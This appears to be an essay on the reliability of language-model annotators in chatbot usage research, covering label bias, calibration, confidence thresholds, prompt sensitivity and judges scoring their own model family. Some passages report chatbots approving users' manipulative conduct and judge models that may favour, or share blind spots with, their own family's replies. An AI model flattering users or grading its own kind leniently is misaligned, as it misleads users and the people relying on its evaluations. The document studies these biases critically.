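*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat users, in part on whether the chatbot had completed their tasks. To judge this, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarized the task in one sentence, explained in another whether the chatbot had completed it, and then chose "completed", "partially completed" or "not completed".

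To test these labels, Hicke and Tomlinson took 300 WildChat conversations, 100 with each label, and labelled them without seeing the model's answers. They skipped some that weren't in English. One of them agreed with the model on 52% of the conversations (kappa 0.29) and the other on 39% (kappa 0.12). They agreed with each other on only 62% (kappa 0.25).

| GPT-4o-mini's label | Annotator 1 agreed | Annotator 2 agreed |
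|---|---|---|
| Completed | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partially completed | 20 of 87 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Not completed | 55 of 93 (59%) | 13 of 98 (13%) |

Hicke and Tomlinson then reweighted these results to match how often the model uses each label across WildChat, which raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%. The rise comes entirely from the "completed" row, which makes up about a third of the test but most of WildChat. A mix of 83% completed, 12% not completed and 5% partially completed reproduces both published figures. For annotator 2, the sum is 0.83 × 95% + 0.12 × 13% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 81%.

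Annotator 2 still rejected 87% of the "not completed" labels, but those labels now have little effect on overall agreement, which would have fallen by less than two points if this annotator had rejected all of them. A reader who saw only the 81% figure would have no reason to distrust the model's count of failed tasks.

With the same mix, a program that labelled every conversation "completed" would agree with annotator 2 about 92% of the time, more often than the model did, and with annotator 1 about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the model. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.29 and 0.18 after the reweighting, so the labels are about as weak as they looked in the balanced test.

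The annotators' labels also imply different true shares of completed tasks, about 70% by annotator 1's standard and 92% by annotator 2's. The model would label 83% of tasks as completed, so it uses its most common label too often by the first standard and too rarely by the second.

Much of this disagreement comes from conversations without a task. For example, someone types "Hi", the chatbot asks how it can help, and the conversation ends. Annotator 2 usually labeled these completed, while annotator 1 usually labeled them not completed. Neither is obviously wrong, because the taxonomy had no label for "no task". Hicke and Tomlinson treat the completion label as a rough measure of how concrete a request was. More active Copilot users had higher completion rates, which may mean only that they made more specific requests.

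### 39 ambivalent replies or 116

In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) sent four chatbots 192 messages in which a user describes behaving manipulatively, selfishly or callously and asks for approval. GPT-4o labelled each reply as corrective (challenges the behavior), reinforcing (approves of it), ambivalent (does some of both) or a refusal (declines to engage). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the same replies as a check.

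| Label | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chosen by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 694 | 614 | 614 |
| Ambivalent | 39 | 116 | 35 |
| Reinforcing | 29 | 32 | 26 |
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 88.7% of the replies, but they would have agreed on about 73% by chance because both called most replies corrective, so kappa was only 0.574. The counts imply that 78 of the 87 disagreements were replies that GPT-4o called corrective and Claude called ambivalent. GPT-4o labeled 5% of the replies ambivalent, while Claude labeled 15% that way.

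Henestrosa and colleagues say that GPT-4o "usually chooses the prevailing signal" in a mixed reply. In one example, a user has told their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's spending, and asks GPT-5 whether it is natural for the parents to trust the user more. GPT-5 answered yes, called this kind of honesty natural and helpful, and advised the user to avoid labels and give the siblings the benefit of the doubt. GPT-4o labelled the reply corrective.

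The guidelines for human annotators define an ambivalent reply as one that contains both reinforcing and corrective elements, and GPT-5's answer arguably does. Claude's more frequent use of the label may therefore be closer to the written definition. But GPT-4o's approach is reasonable if a researcher wants to know a reply's main message. The comparison shows that the two models draw the line in different places, but it doesn't show which of them is biased.

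Compared with human labels, GPT-4o showed a different bias, mainly making replies look more critical of the user than they were. Three people labelled 55 replies, and at least two of them agreed on 52. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 83% of those (kappa 0.768). It chose "ambivalent" slightly more often than the people did, 13 times compared with 10, and missed six of the 20 replies that they called reinforcing.

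The check used replies from older chatbots, though, and sampled roughly equal numbers of each of GPT-4o's labels. People confirmed only eight of the 12 "corrective" labels. If people confirmed each label at the same rate in the final data, where 90% of the labels are "corrective", the 83% accuracy would fall to about 68%. Reweighting raised the agreement in Hicke and Tomlinson's study because the most common label there was also the most reliable, which isn't true here. The 68% is probably too low, because all the "corrective" replies in the sample answered the mildest messages, where the right label is least clear. Asking people to label the 78 disputed replies would be a much better test and would take little work.

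### Labels with a head start

A model can also be biased towards a label before it is given a conversation to sort. This bias, called a label prior, is easiest to measure in a model whose probabilities are available. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a prompt asks for a label, each label's name therefore has a probability, and the model normally returns the most likely one.

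In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, two film reviews, one labelled negative and one labelled positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for the third, whereas an unbiased model would have rated the two labels equally likely.

"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often among the examples in the prompt, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and labels whose names are common words. When it sorted a balanced set of texts into 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A model that favours some labels may still distinguish the categories well. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but it would have been 94% accurate if the threshold for a positive label had been a probability of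 68% instead of 50%.

A text's vocabulary alone can also push a model toward a label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave random English words to GPT-J, a small open model, and asked whether they were hateful or neutral. The model favored neither label. When they instead drew random words from a collection of tweets used to study hate speech, the probability of "hate" rose to 95%, even though about half the tweets in that collection weren't hateful. Similarly, medical words in a chat log might lead a model to label the conversation as health even if the user is writing a hospital drama.

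Newer models still have label priors, though often smaller ones. Bhatt and Ivanova (*RBCorr*, 2026) tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on questions with fixed answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even though half the correct answers were yes and half were no. The version trained to follow instructions gave its more common answer about 63% of the time. Larger models were also usually less biased.

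These questions had clear answers. A model's prior should matter most when the text leaves the answer open, as many chat messages do. Usage taxonomies also have category names of very different lengths, such as "other" and "relationships and personal reflection". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can favour a label because of its length, and that most earlier corrections handled only single-token labels.

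### Dividing out the prior

Zhao and colleagues' correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real message by its probability for a blank one. Here is an example with invented numbers and three of the ChatGPT topics:

| | Practical Guidance | Seeking Information | Self-Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Real message | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
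| Real message ÷ blank input | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

Without the correction, the model would choose Practical Guidance. But compared with the blank input, the message made that topic slightly less likely and Self-Expression one and a half times as likely, so after the division the model chooses Self-Expression.

The result depends on finding a neutral input, and "N/A" often isn't neutral. Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" made GPT-J lean toward "positive" on film reviews. They got better results with random words taken from the texts they wanted to label. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, calibrating with blank inputs raised the base Llama model's accuracy on most yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 10 to 14 points on four-option questions.

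Bhatt and Ivanova's own method estimates the prior from about 100 real questions with known answers, split equally among the possible answers. It worked better on most of their yes-or-no questions, but when a correction calculated for one prompt or model was applied to another, it kept most of its benefit only about 10% of the time. A company would need to recalculate the correction whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

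Another method, batch calibration, subtracts each label's average score across the data, so it needs no known answers. This is risky for usage figures. If Practical Guidance has a high average partly because many people ask for guidance, the method subtracts that real popularity along with any bias and makes the shares more equal.

All these methods need the label probabilities, which many current models don't provide. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, says that the interface ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves their field empty. OpenAI's restrictions vary. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, says that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for labels got probabilities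 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list after requiring the answer in a fixed format.

A researcher who can't see the label probabilities can send a blank message many times and count the labels. This may reveal a strong prior, but if the taxonomy has an "unclear" option, as ChatGPT's does, a good annotator should choose it for a blank message. The count would then show little about the model's preference between guidance and personal reflection. Correcting the label's probability probably won't help if the model writes an explanation first, as GPT-4o-mini did in Hicke and Tomlinson's study, because the explanation will already have settled the label.

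### A good bet can still give the wrong share

Favouring a common label isn't always a mistake. If half of all messages are requests for guidance, 30% seek information and 20% are self-expression, as in the blank-input row of the example, then the model's starting probabilities are accurate. If 45% of messages like the one in the example are also requests for guidance, "Practical Guidance" is the best single guess, and dividing by the blank-input probabilities would replace it with a worse one.

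Yet choosing the best guess for each message can produce the wrong totals. If 1,000 messages all look like this one, a model that always chooses the most likely label will put all 1,000 under Practical Guidance, when only 450 belong there and 300 are self-expression. The company could instead add up the probabilities, which would give 450, 250 and 300. This works only if the company has access to the probabilities and they are accurate, so that 30% of the messages given a 30% chance of being self-expression are self-expression.

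Forcing one label on a mixed conversation can produce the same results as a bias toward the most common label. The man who asked for help with a message to his brother and then for company wanted both. A model that labels his conversation "writing" leaves out the second request because the taxonomy allows only one label, not because the model has a bad prior or too little information. If most mixed conversations include a practical request and the model always labels that part, practical categories will be overcounted and personal ones undercounted.

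*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) used both single and multiple labels in a study of 11,000 health conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had to assign each conversation to one of 21 medical specialties, but could give a message several codes for what the user was doing. A conversation about depression after a cancer diagnosis has to go under either mental health or oncology, although a message in it can be coded as both a description of symptoms and a question about treatment.

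Allowing several labels per conversation can change the figures substantially. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, the topic shares for WildChat add up to 296%, so the average conversation received about three topics. Adult and illicit content appeared in 4.6% of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson allowed only one subject per conversation, and 0.4% of conversations from less active WildChat users were labelled adult. The one-subject limit can't explain the whole gap, because the models, categories and samples also differed, and a model that may choose several topics may choose too many. But the limit could explain part of it, since an erotic story can count as both fiction and adult content when several labels are allowed, and only as one of them when they aren't.

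Each explanation can be checked in a different way. If a label gains messages when researchers change only its name, a label prior is the likely cause. If people who read the full conversations confirm the common label for most of the doubtful ones, the model's choice is a reasonable guess. If people also want to give those conversations two labels, the problem lies in the taxonomy. The errors in OpenAI's ChatGPT test didn't simply favour common topics, so a prior toward common labels explains them only partly at best. Being forced to pick one side can't explain why GPT-4o labelled so few replies ambivalent in Henestrosa and colleagues' study, because the taxonomy had a label for mixed replies and GPT-4o apparently chose the dominant side anyway.

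### What a confidence threshold removes

Researchers sometimes deal with doubtful labels by keeping only those the model is confident about. *Dataset Signatures* used GPT-5.6-luna with a confidence threshold of 0.7. For each set of categories, it calculated shares only from conversations with "complete accepted annotations", and it doesn't report how many conversations this excluded.

A confidence threshold can make the labels more accurate but the categories' shares less accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are role play, which is often hard to tell from fiction or a sincere conversation. The model's confidence passes the threshold for 50 of these and about 810 of the other 900, and all of those labels are correct. Role play then makes up only 5.8% of the 860 conversations the researchers keep, instead of 10%. Excluding conversations distorts the share just as refusals do.

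Long conversations may be especially likely to be excluded. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports that the AI Observatory, the source of the taxonomy, covers 85,633 exchanges in 24,521 conversations. If every exchange must pass the threshold, and each has an independent 95% chance of passing, 95% of conversations with one exchange will remain but only 60% of those with ten. Role play and emotional conversations could therefore be excluded more often than quick factual questions.

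An "out of scope" label can act as a threshold too. Paruchuri and colleagues told Gemini to use such codes for messages unrelated to health, but the model also generally used them when it was uncertain. The researchers then dropped every conversation in which more than half of the user's messages had one, which reduced the collection from roughly 13,500 conversations to 11,000. Most of the dropped conversations may well have been irrelevant, but some could have come from people describing a health problem in ways that were hard for the model to classify.

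Thresholds can also distort comparisons. In *Dataset Signatures*, role play was about three times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in WildChat. If the model was confident about role play less often in WildChat, perhaps because users there set scenes less explicitly, part of that gap would come from the threshold. Publishing the number of excluded conversations for each dataset would show how large the effect could be, and reading a random sample of them would show which categories they belong to.

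## Thirty-seven annotation tasks rerun: how wording and model choice change conclusions

Researchers choose many settings before they count anything, including the confidence threshold, the model, the wording of the prompt and how much of each conversation the model reads. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such choices matter by repeating 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest about half the time.

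The "hacking" in the title means reaching a wrong conclusion because of how someone set up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. None of the tasks used chatbot conversations, so the rates don't carry over to usage figures, but the reasons for the errors probably do.

### The same question, answered twice

The texts include tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and essays that 11-year-olds wrote in 1969. The models range from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Baumann and colleagues took prompts from earlier studies where they could, and had another OpenAI model, o3, paraphrase them until each task had at least five prompts. The experiment produced 13 million labels.

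The researchers then used the labels to compare groups of texts, as a social scientist would. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses, first with human labels and then with each usable combination of model and prompt. A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

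The model's labels can lead to four kinds of error. Suppose a company wants to know whether companionship chats have become more common. The labels could show a change when human labels show none (a false positive, or Type I error), or miss a real change (Type II). They could also show a fall when the share rose (Type S, for sign), or show the right direction but the wrong size (Type M, for magnitude).

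| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a real difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reverses a real difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is the fraction of wrong conclusions a researcher could expect if half of the hypotheses were true.

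Larger models missed fewer real differences but reported almost as many false ones as smaller models. The false-positive rate was between 26% and 33% for all 18 models. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, because their errors don't depend on which group a text belongs to. The models' errors evidently depended on the group at least some of the time, so they were biased and not just noisy.

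Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the human figure. If a usage report put the growth in companionship conversations at 50%, that figure could be badly wrong even if those conversations did increase.

Some of the false positives are less serious than they sound. If the p value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's, the study counts the model's result as a false positive, even though the two results are nearly identical. Baumann and colleagues found that the two estimates differed significantly in 45% of GPT-4o's false positives, so more than half could be small shifts across the significance threshold. About half of the hypotheses also came from splits that few researchers would choose, such as long texts against short ones.

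### Picking a combination that gives the desired answer

The rates in the table apply to someone who picks a prompt without looking at the result. Someone who tries every combination of model and prompt and keeps the one that gives the result they want can reach wrong conclusions much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in about 68%.

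Weak models account for part of this. But even with only the seven best models, at least one combination of model and wording produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed the direction of 19.9% of the real differences. A reviewer who saw only the chosen combination would have little reason to object.

The 69.7% figure is somewhat reassuring, though. Seven models with at least five prompts each make about 35 combinations. If each had an independent 26% chance of a false positive, nearly every hypothesis would have had at least one. About 30% had none, so the errors must cluster, with some comparisons producing false positives in many models and others in few. This clustering also makes agreement between models weaker evidence that a result is real. For 61.1% of the hypotheses, Baumann and colleagues could still find two top models that gave the same false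 result with the same prompt.

### Why prompts can matter and explain almost nothing

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices explain less than 1% of the variance in risk. This is compatible with wording changing a study's conclusions, because a prompt choice can change the answer without changing how often the answer is wrong.

Suppose a company compares the share of chats that were for companionship last year and this year, and the true share is 10% in both. Wording A asks for the chat's main purpose, and wording B asks whether the user seems to want company. This year, lonely users more often start with a practical request, so A misses some of them. People who only want practical help have also become chattier, so B counts some of them by mistake.

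| | Last year | This year | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10% | 10% | None |
| Wording A | 10% | 9% | Down by a tenth |
| Wording B | 10% | 11% | Up by a tenth |

With 10,000 chats from each year, both wordings show a statistically significant change that is wrong, so wording explains none of the variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. The average of the two results is correct. But a company can choose wording B if it wants to report growth, or A if it wants to report a decline.

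With 5,000 chats from each year, neither change would be significant, so the company would correctly report no clear trend under either wording. Small shifts matter most near the significance threshold. In the study, the risk of a false positive approached 70% when the p value from human labels was just above 0.05.

Usage reports often rely on much larger samples than the study, which used at most about 10,000 texts per task. If a company compared a million chats from each of two years, a change in a category's share from 10% to 10.1% would be statistically significant. The company would rarely miss a real change, but it would also mistake very small differences in labelling error for changes in behavior.

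Changing the wording between years is even riskier. If wording A gives 9% and wording B gives 11% for the same chats, a company that switches from A to B will report growth of 22% even if nothing has changed.

The figure of less than 1% is also a share of only the variance explained by a regression that predicted whether a conclusion would be wrong. All the factors in the regression together explained only 15.4% of the variance. Whether human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of that explained variance, the task for 20.8%, and the labels' accuracy for 7.7%.

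The regression included only two features of the prompt, and paraphrasing wasn't one of them. Whether the prompt included examples accounted for 0.1%, and whether it was short or detailed accounted for 0.01%. The regression also held accuracy constant, so any benefit from a prompt that made the labels more accurate counted under accuracy. This matters because the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points on average in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

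The regression is good evidence that adding examples or detail to a prompt won't by itself protect a study from wrong conclusions, but it doesn't show that rewording a prompt is harmless. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt about investors shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings with the same intended meaning. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

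### From manifestos to chats

Two of the 37 tasks are the most like sorting chatbot conversations, because the model had to choose from a long list of topics. GPT-4o's overall risk was 21% when it sorted British survey answers into 48 issues, and 41% when it sorted manifesto sentences into 46. Both kinds of text are short and mostly about one thing, while a chat can change subject several times.

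The study's tasks may also have been too easy. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so they could treat the human labels as correct. Nobody can filter a company's traffic this way, and people often disagree about the topic of a chat. The study found no link between human agreement and risk, but this is weak evidence because only five tasks had any measured disagreement left.

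On the other hand, all 18 models are now old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee better conclusions. Yue and Vance, who found that Claude Haiku 5.5 mistakes the word "you" for toxicity, drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments and checked whether toxicity rises, falls or stays level deeper in a thread. In 70% to 100% of the samples, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion than human labels did. They also prove that a model's labels could agree almost perfectly with people's overall (a kappa of 0.9) and still show a steep rise or fall that isn't real.

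### Choices in a usage study

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published studies, found wide variation in how researchers set up their models and little guidance on choosing a setup. Studies of chatbot usage involve the same kinds of choices, starting with what to label.

Studies that borrow the categories from OpenAI's ChatGPT study often apply them to a different unit. Other studies label each message separately, as *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) does with questions about online security in WildChat.

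| Study | What receives a label | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT study | One message per conversation | The message and up to ten earlier ones |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (topics) | The whole conversation | The first five exchanges |
| *Safety Nudges* | The whole conversation | The user's messages, without the replies |
| *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* | Each user message | That message alone |

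Counting messages instead of conversations can greatly change a category's share, even if every label is correct. Suppose users send two messages each in 90 conversations about homework and 40 messages each in ten role-play conversations. Role play makes up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the messages (400 of 580). Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one study's share of messages with another's share of conversations will see a difference in behavior that doesn't exist.

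Each limit on what the model reads can cause different mistakes. If it reads only the first five exchanges, it will miss a personal problem that someone brings up after an hour of homework. Leaving out the chatbot's replies keeps them from influencing the label, which is sensible if the study is about what users want. But if the chatbot offers to play a character and the user writes "yes, go on", the user's words alone don't reveal the role play. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their WildChat labels are simplified because of limited context and mixed goals.

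When a researcher rewrites a category's definition, the model may still be influenced more by the category's name. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling the definitions in three sets of political categories, so that the definition of "rally" might appear under "march". Mistral 7B, a small open model, followed the new definition for 11% of news reports about protests and kept to the original meaning of the name for 56%. For manifesto sentences, the figures were 3% and 30%.

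This is a harsh test, because few researchers would give a category a definition that contradicts its name. A larger model might also follow instructions better. Even definitions that matched the names didn't always help, though. Adding them to a bare list of names raised Mistral's F1 from 45 to 55 points on reports of political violence, but changed it by only about a point on the other two sets. If a company narrows its definition of "relationships and personal reflection" and keeps the name, its model may still use the old meaning, so a new name would probably be safer.

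Mishra and colleagues also gave Mistral the 20 labelled reports most similar to the one it had to classify. This raised its F1 on political violence from 55 to 77. On the two sets with large gains, copying the most common label among the similar texts, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. When the researchers changed the labels on the examples, the model's answers shifted towards the new labels. Randomly chosen examples made the model less accurate.

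Examples in a prompt can therefore define a category, regardless of the written definition. If someone moved the example "Im feeling worried" from personal reflection to health in OpenAI's topic prompt, the model might also label many similar messages as health.

GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of its prompt, but this may be a smaller problem in newer models. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three simple classification tasks for gemma4-31b, an open Google model, and the model changed its answer for three of 246 items (1.2%). For comparison, Haiku changed 2.4% of its toxicity labels when Yue and Vance ran the same prompt again on the same comments. The tasks in *Maya a1* had at most five options, though, and the model got about 97% or more of the answers right. Order probably matters more when a message could belong to several of 24 categories.

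Wording choices that can change conclusions include the instruction in Clio's prompts to prefer harmful titles and the term used for the harm. Haiku found far more toxicity than hate speech in the same Reddit posts, so a report on "harmful" chats needs to state exactly what the model was told to look for.

### Reading several conversations by the same person

No study from 2026 seems to have systematically varied the prompts used to label chat logs and published how each category's share of conversations changed. Daepp and Slaughter (2026) came closest in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, where they improved their labels by giving the model more context.

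GPT-4o-mini classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care, leisure, or too unclear to tell. Many questions are hard to place without knowing who is asking. For example, "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" could come from a nursing student or from someone who feels ill.

The model therefore read up to 20 conversations by the same user and wrote a short profile describing the person's job or studies, with guidelines for sorting their conversations. It then labelled each conversation, with the profile included in its prompt. Daepp and Slaughter report a "large increase in accuracy" from this step on their development data but give no figure. The human annotators had also found that a person's other conversations often made a label clearer.

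In a separate test on 756 conversations, kappa was 0.61 between the two human annotators, and 0.66 and 0.55 between the model and each of them. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second person. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.74 between the model and the human consensus, but this covers only the 70% of conversations on which both people agreed, presumably the easier ones.

A profile can also introduce errors. If it describes a user as a nursing student, the model will probably label the diabetes question as schooling, even if she is asking because her mother is ill. An error in the profile can affect all 20 of her conversations. The human annotators might make the same assumption after reading her other chats, and the test would then count the mistake as correct.

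Such errors would make people's use look more uniform than it is. Among users who had at least one conversation labelled as schooling, 58% had most of their conversations labelled that way, compared with 31% for leisure. Students may use the chatbot mostly for schoolwork, but the profiles could have produced part of the difference. The profiles could also have exaggerated the study's main finding, that schooling makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, if more of the users there were students.

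More context doesn't always help. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, the false rise in toxicity deeper in the thread grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

Daepp and Slaughter could have measured the profiles' influence by labelling some conversations with no profile, with the user's own, and with a stranger's. If a stranger's profile often changed the label of a conversation whose purpose was clear from its text, the model would be relying too much on the profile. Researchers could run a similar test of wording on WildChat at little expense. They could label the same few thousand messages with several paraphrases of OpenAI's published prompt, shuffle the order of the 24 categories, and report each category's highest and lowest share.

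## Models judging conversations from their own family

Companies usually choose their own models to categorize their chatbots' conversations, so the annotator and the chatbot come from the same family. If a model judges replies that resemble its own more leniently, the company will publish figures that make its chatbot look better than it is.

Six studies from 2026 tested whether models favour their own family when judging replies, and the results range from no detectable effect to a strong one. The studies give some reason to distrust a company's figures on how well its chatbot did, but little to distrust its figures on what people asked for.

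### Labels for requests and labels for replies

Favouritism is more likely to affect labels that describe the chatbot's conduct, such as whether it refused, completed the task, caused harm or satisfied the user, than labels that describe the topic. If Claude helps a user with a tax form and then labels the conversation "personal finance", the label makes Claude's reply look neither better nor worse. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds at users' tasks depend on labels that describe conduct.

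Some labels depend on both the user's request and the chatbot's reply. If an annotator reads the reply before deciding whether a conversation is harmful, judging the reply generously could make the request seem more innocent too.

Models seem to agree more about users than about replies. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, collected 3,000 replies by GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A model from each family then judged all of the replies. The judges disagreed about whether the user was in crisis on only 6.8% of the messages. Their agreement beyond chance (on a scale like kappa) was 0.80 for the crisis label and 0.40 for the reply's overall grade. The comparison is rough, because the crisis label is a yes or no and the grade runs from 0 to 5.

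Even on the crisis label, Claude flagged 16.2% of the messages, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%.

### Favouritism and shared blind spots

A model can misjudge its own family's replies without preferring them. Suppose Claude has learned the wrong dose for a common medicine. It gives a user that dose, and when Claude later labels the conversation, it marks the reply as correct. It would accept the same mistake from ChatGPT, so this isn't favouritism. But Claude makes this mistake more often than ChatGPT does, so the labels overstate Claude's accuracy more than ChatGPT's. A shared gap in knowledge like this could also have hidden errors in Clio's test, where Claude labelled conversations it had written.

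A model may also judge replies by the standards that shaped its own. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models respond to people in distress, using 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's side. When a model's reply lost marks for missing something the clinicians had asked for, such as a suitable crisis line, the researchers showed the model that reply next to one that included it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could tell which reply met the requirement after reading the requirement, but didn't consider that reply better when it hadn't read it.

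This preference apparently did not extend to other models in the same family. When the better reply came from one of them, the judge chose it 27.7% of the time, compared with 33.9% when it came from a model in a different family.

Models from different families can share the same bias. Keeman and Keeman also had a psychologist rate some of the replies. Where the judges and the psychologist disagreed most about empathy, all three judges gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow replies that the psychologist rated 1 or 2. This evidence is limited because it relies on one psychologist, who also helped design the rating scale. But if the psychologist is right, replacing Claude with Gemini as the annotator would not fix this bias, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it.

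### Separating leniency from own-family bias

A judge that gives everyone high scores will also give its own family high scores. To separate this leniency from favouritism, researchers have several judges score replies from several chatbots, including their own families', and divide each score into parts:

score = judge effect + responder effect + own-family remainder

The judge effect is how generous the judge is to everyone. The responder effect is how well the chatbot does with all the judges, and the remainder is whatever extra a judge gives to its own family. (A real analysis also has an overall average and some random error.)

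In this invented example, three judges decide what percentage of each family's replies were successful:

| | Family A's replies | Family B's replies | Family C's replies | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Judge B | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Judge C | 60 | 65 | 55 | 60 |

Judge A gives its own family's replies 80%, 15 points above the other two judges' average of 65%. It is also 15 points above the other judges on replies from families B and C. Subtracting this general difference leaves an own-family remainder of zero, so the higher score for its own family isn't evidence of favouritism. Judge C scores its own family 15 points below the other judges, but its remainder is also zero because it scores the other families lower by the same amount on average.

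If judge A did favour its family and called 86% of those replies successful, its gap would be 21 points on those replies and 17 points over all replies. The 4-point difference understates the 6 points of favouritism because the favoured replies also raise judge A's overall average.

Differences in leniency between judges can distort comparisons between companies even when no judge favours its own family. If each company in the example published its own judge's figure, family A would appear to lead with 80%, ahead of B with 75% and C with 55%, although all three judges rate family B's replies highest.

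### Gemini's 0.99-point gap

Keeman and Keeman report that Gemini scored its own family's replies 0.99 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own about 0.12 points below it. They call Gemini's gap a self-preference premium. They also found that Gemini was the most lenient judge overall, but they did not subtract that leniency from the gap. Their published averages make this easy to do:

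| Judge | Gap on its own family's replies | Gap on all replies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.64 | +0.52 |

Most of Gemini's gap comes from general leniency. After accounting for leniency, Claude has the largest remaining gap. It seemed slightly hard on its own family, but it was much harder on replies from other families.

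Even Gemini's 0.29 is doubtful evidence of favouritism. Gemini gave its own family's replies an average of 4.14 and Claude gave them 2.68, which implies that GPT-5 gave them about 3.64. Gemini therefore scored these replies 0.50 points higher than GPT-5 did, almost the same as the 0.51-point gap between the two across all replies. The 0.29 comes from Claude's unusually low scores for Gemini's replies, which may reflect bias against those replies or real faults in them.

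Claude's remainder could partly come from the scale, which stops at 5. If all three judges thought Claude's replies were excellent, the lenient judges would have had little room to score them higher than Claude did.

### Scoring replies against set criteria

Rein and colleagues separated leniency from favouritism and found that models did not materially favour their own family. Clinicians had approved about ten yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, and three models checked the replies against them. On a scale from 0 to 100, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored replies 7.5 points above the judges' average, Claude Opus 4.8 scored them 1.6 points below it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.9 below. After adjusting for these overall differences, the study found that Maverick scored its own replies 0.9 points lower than expected, Opus 1.2 higher and Gemini 0.4 lower. Random variation could easily produce differences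 of this size, since the gaps between actual and expected scores across all pairings of judge and model had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

Maverick resembles judge A in the invented example, and it could have caused a false alarm about family bias. The highest-scoring chatbot, Muse Spark 1.2, is also from Meta, and its score fell by 6.9 points when Rein and colleagues removed Maverick from the panel. But the 14 models unrelated to any judge lost 7.6 points on average. Scores fell because Maverick, the most lenient judge, had supplied many of the yes votes, and both remaining judges now had to approve a reply for it to pass. Muse Spark had evidently gained no extra benefit from having a Meta judge. None of the 11 models with a judge from their own family lost over 0.2 points more than the unrelated models did.

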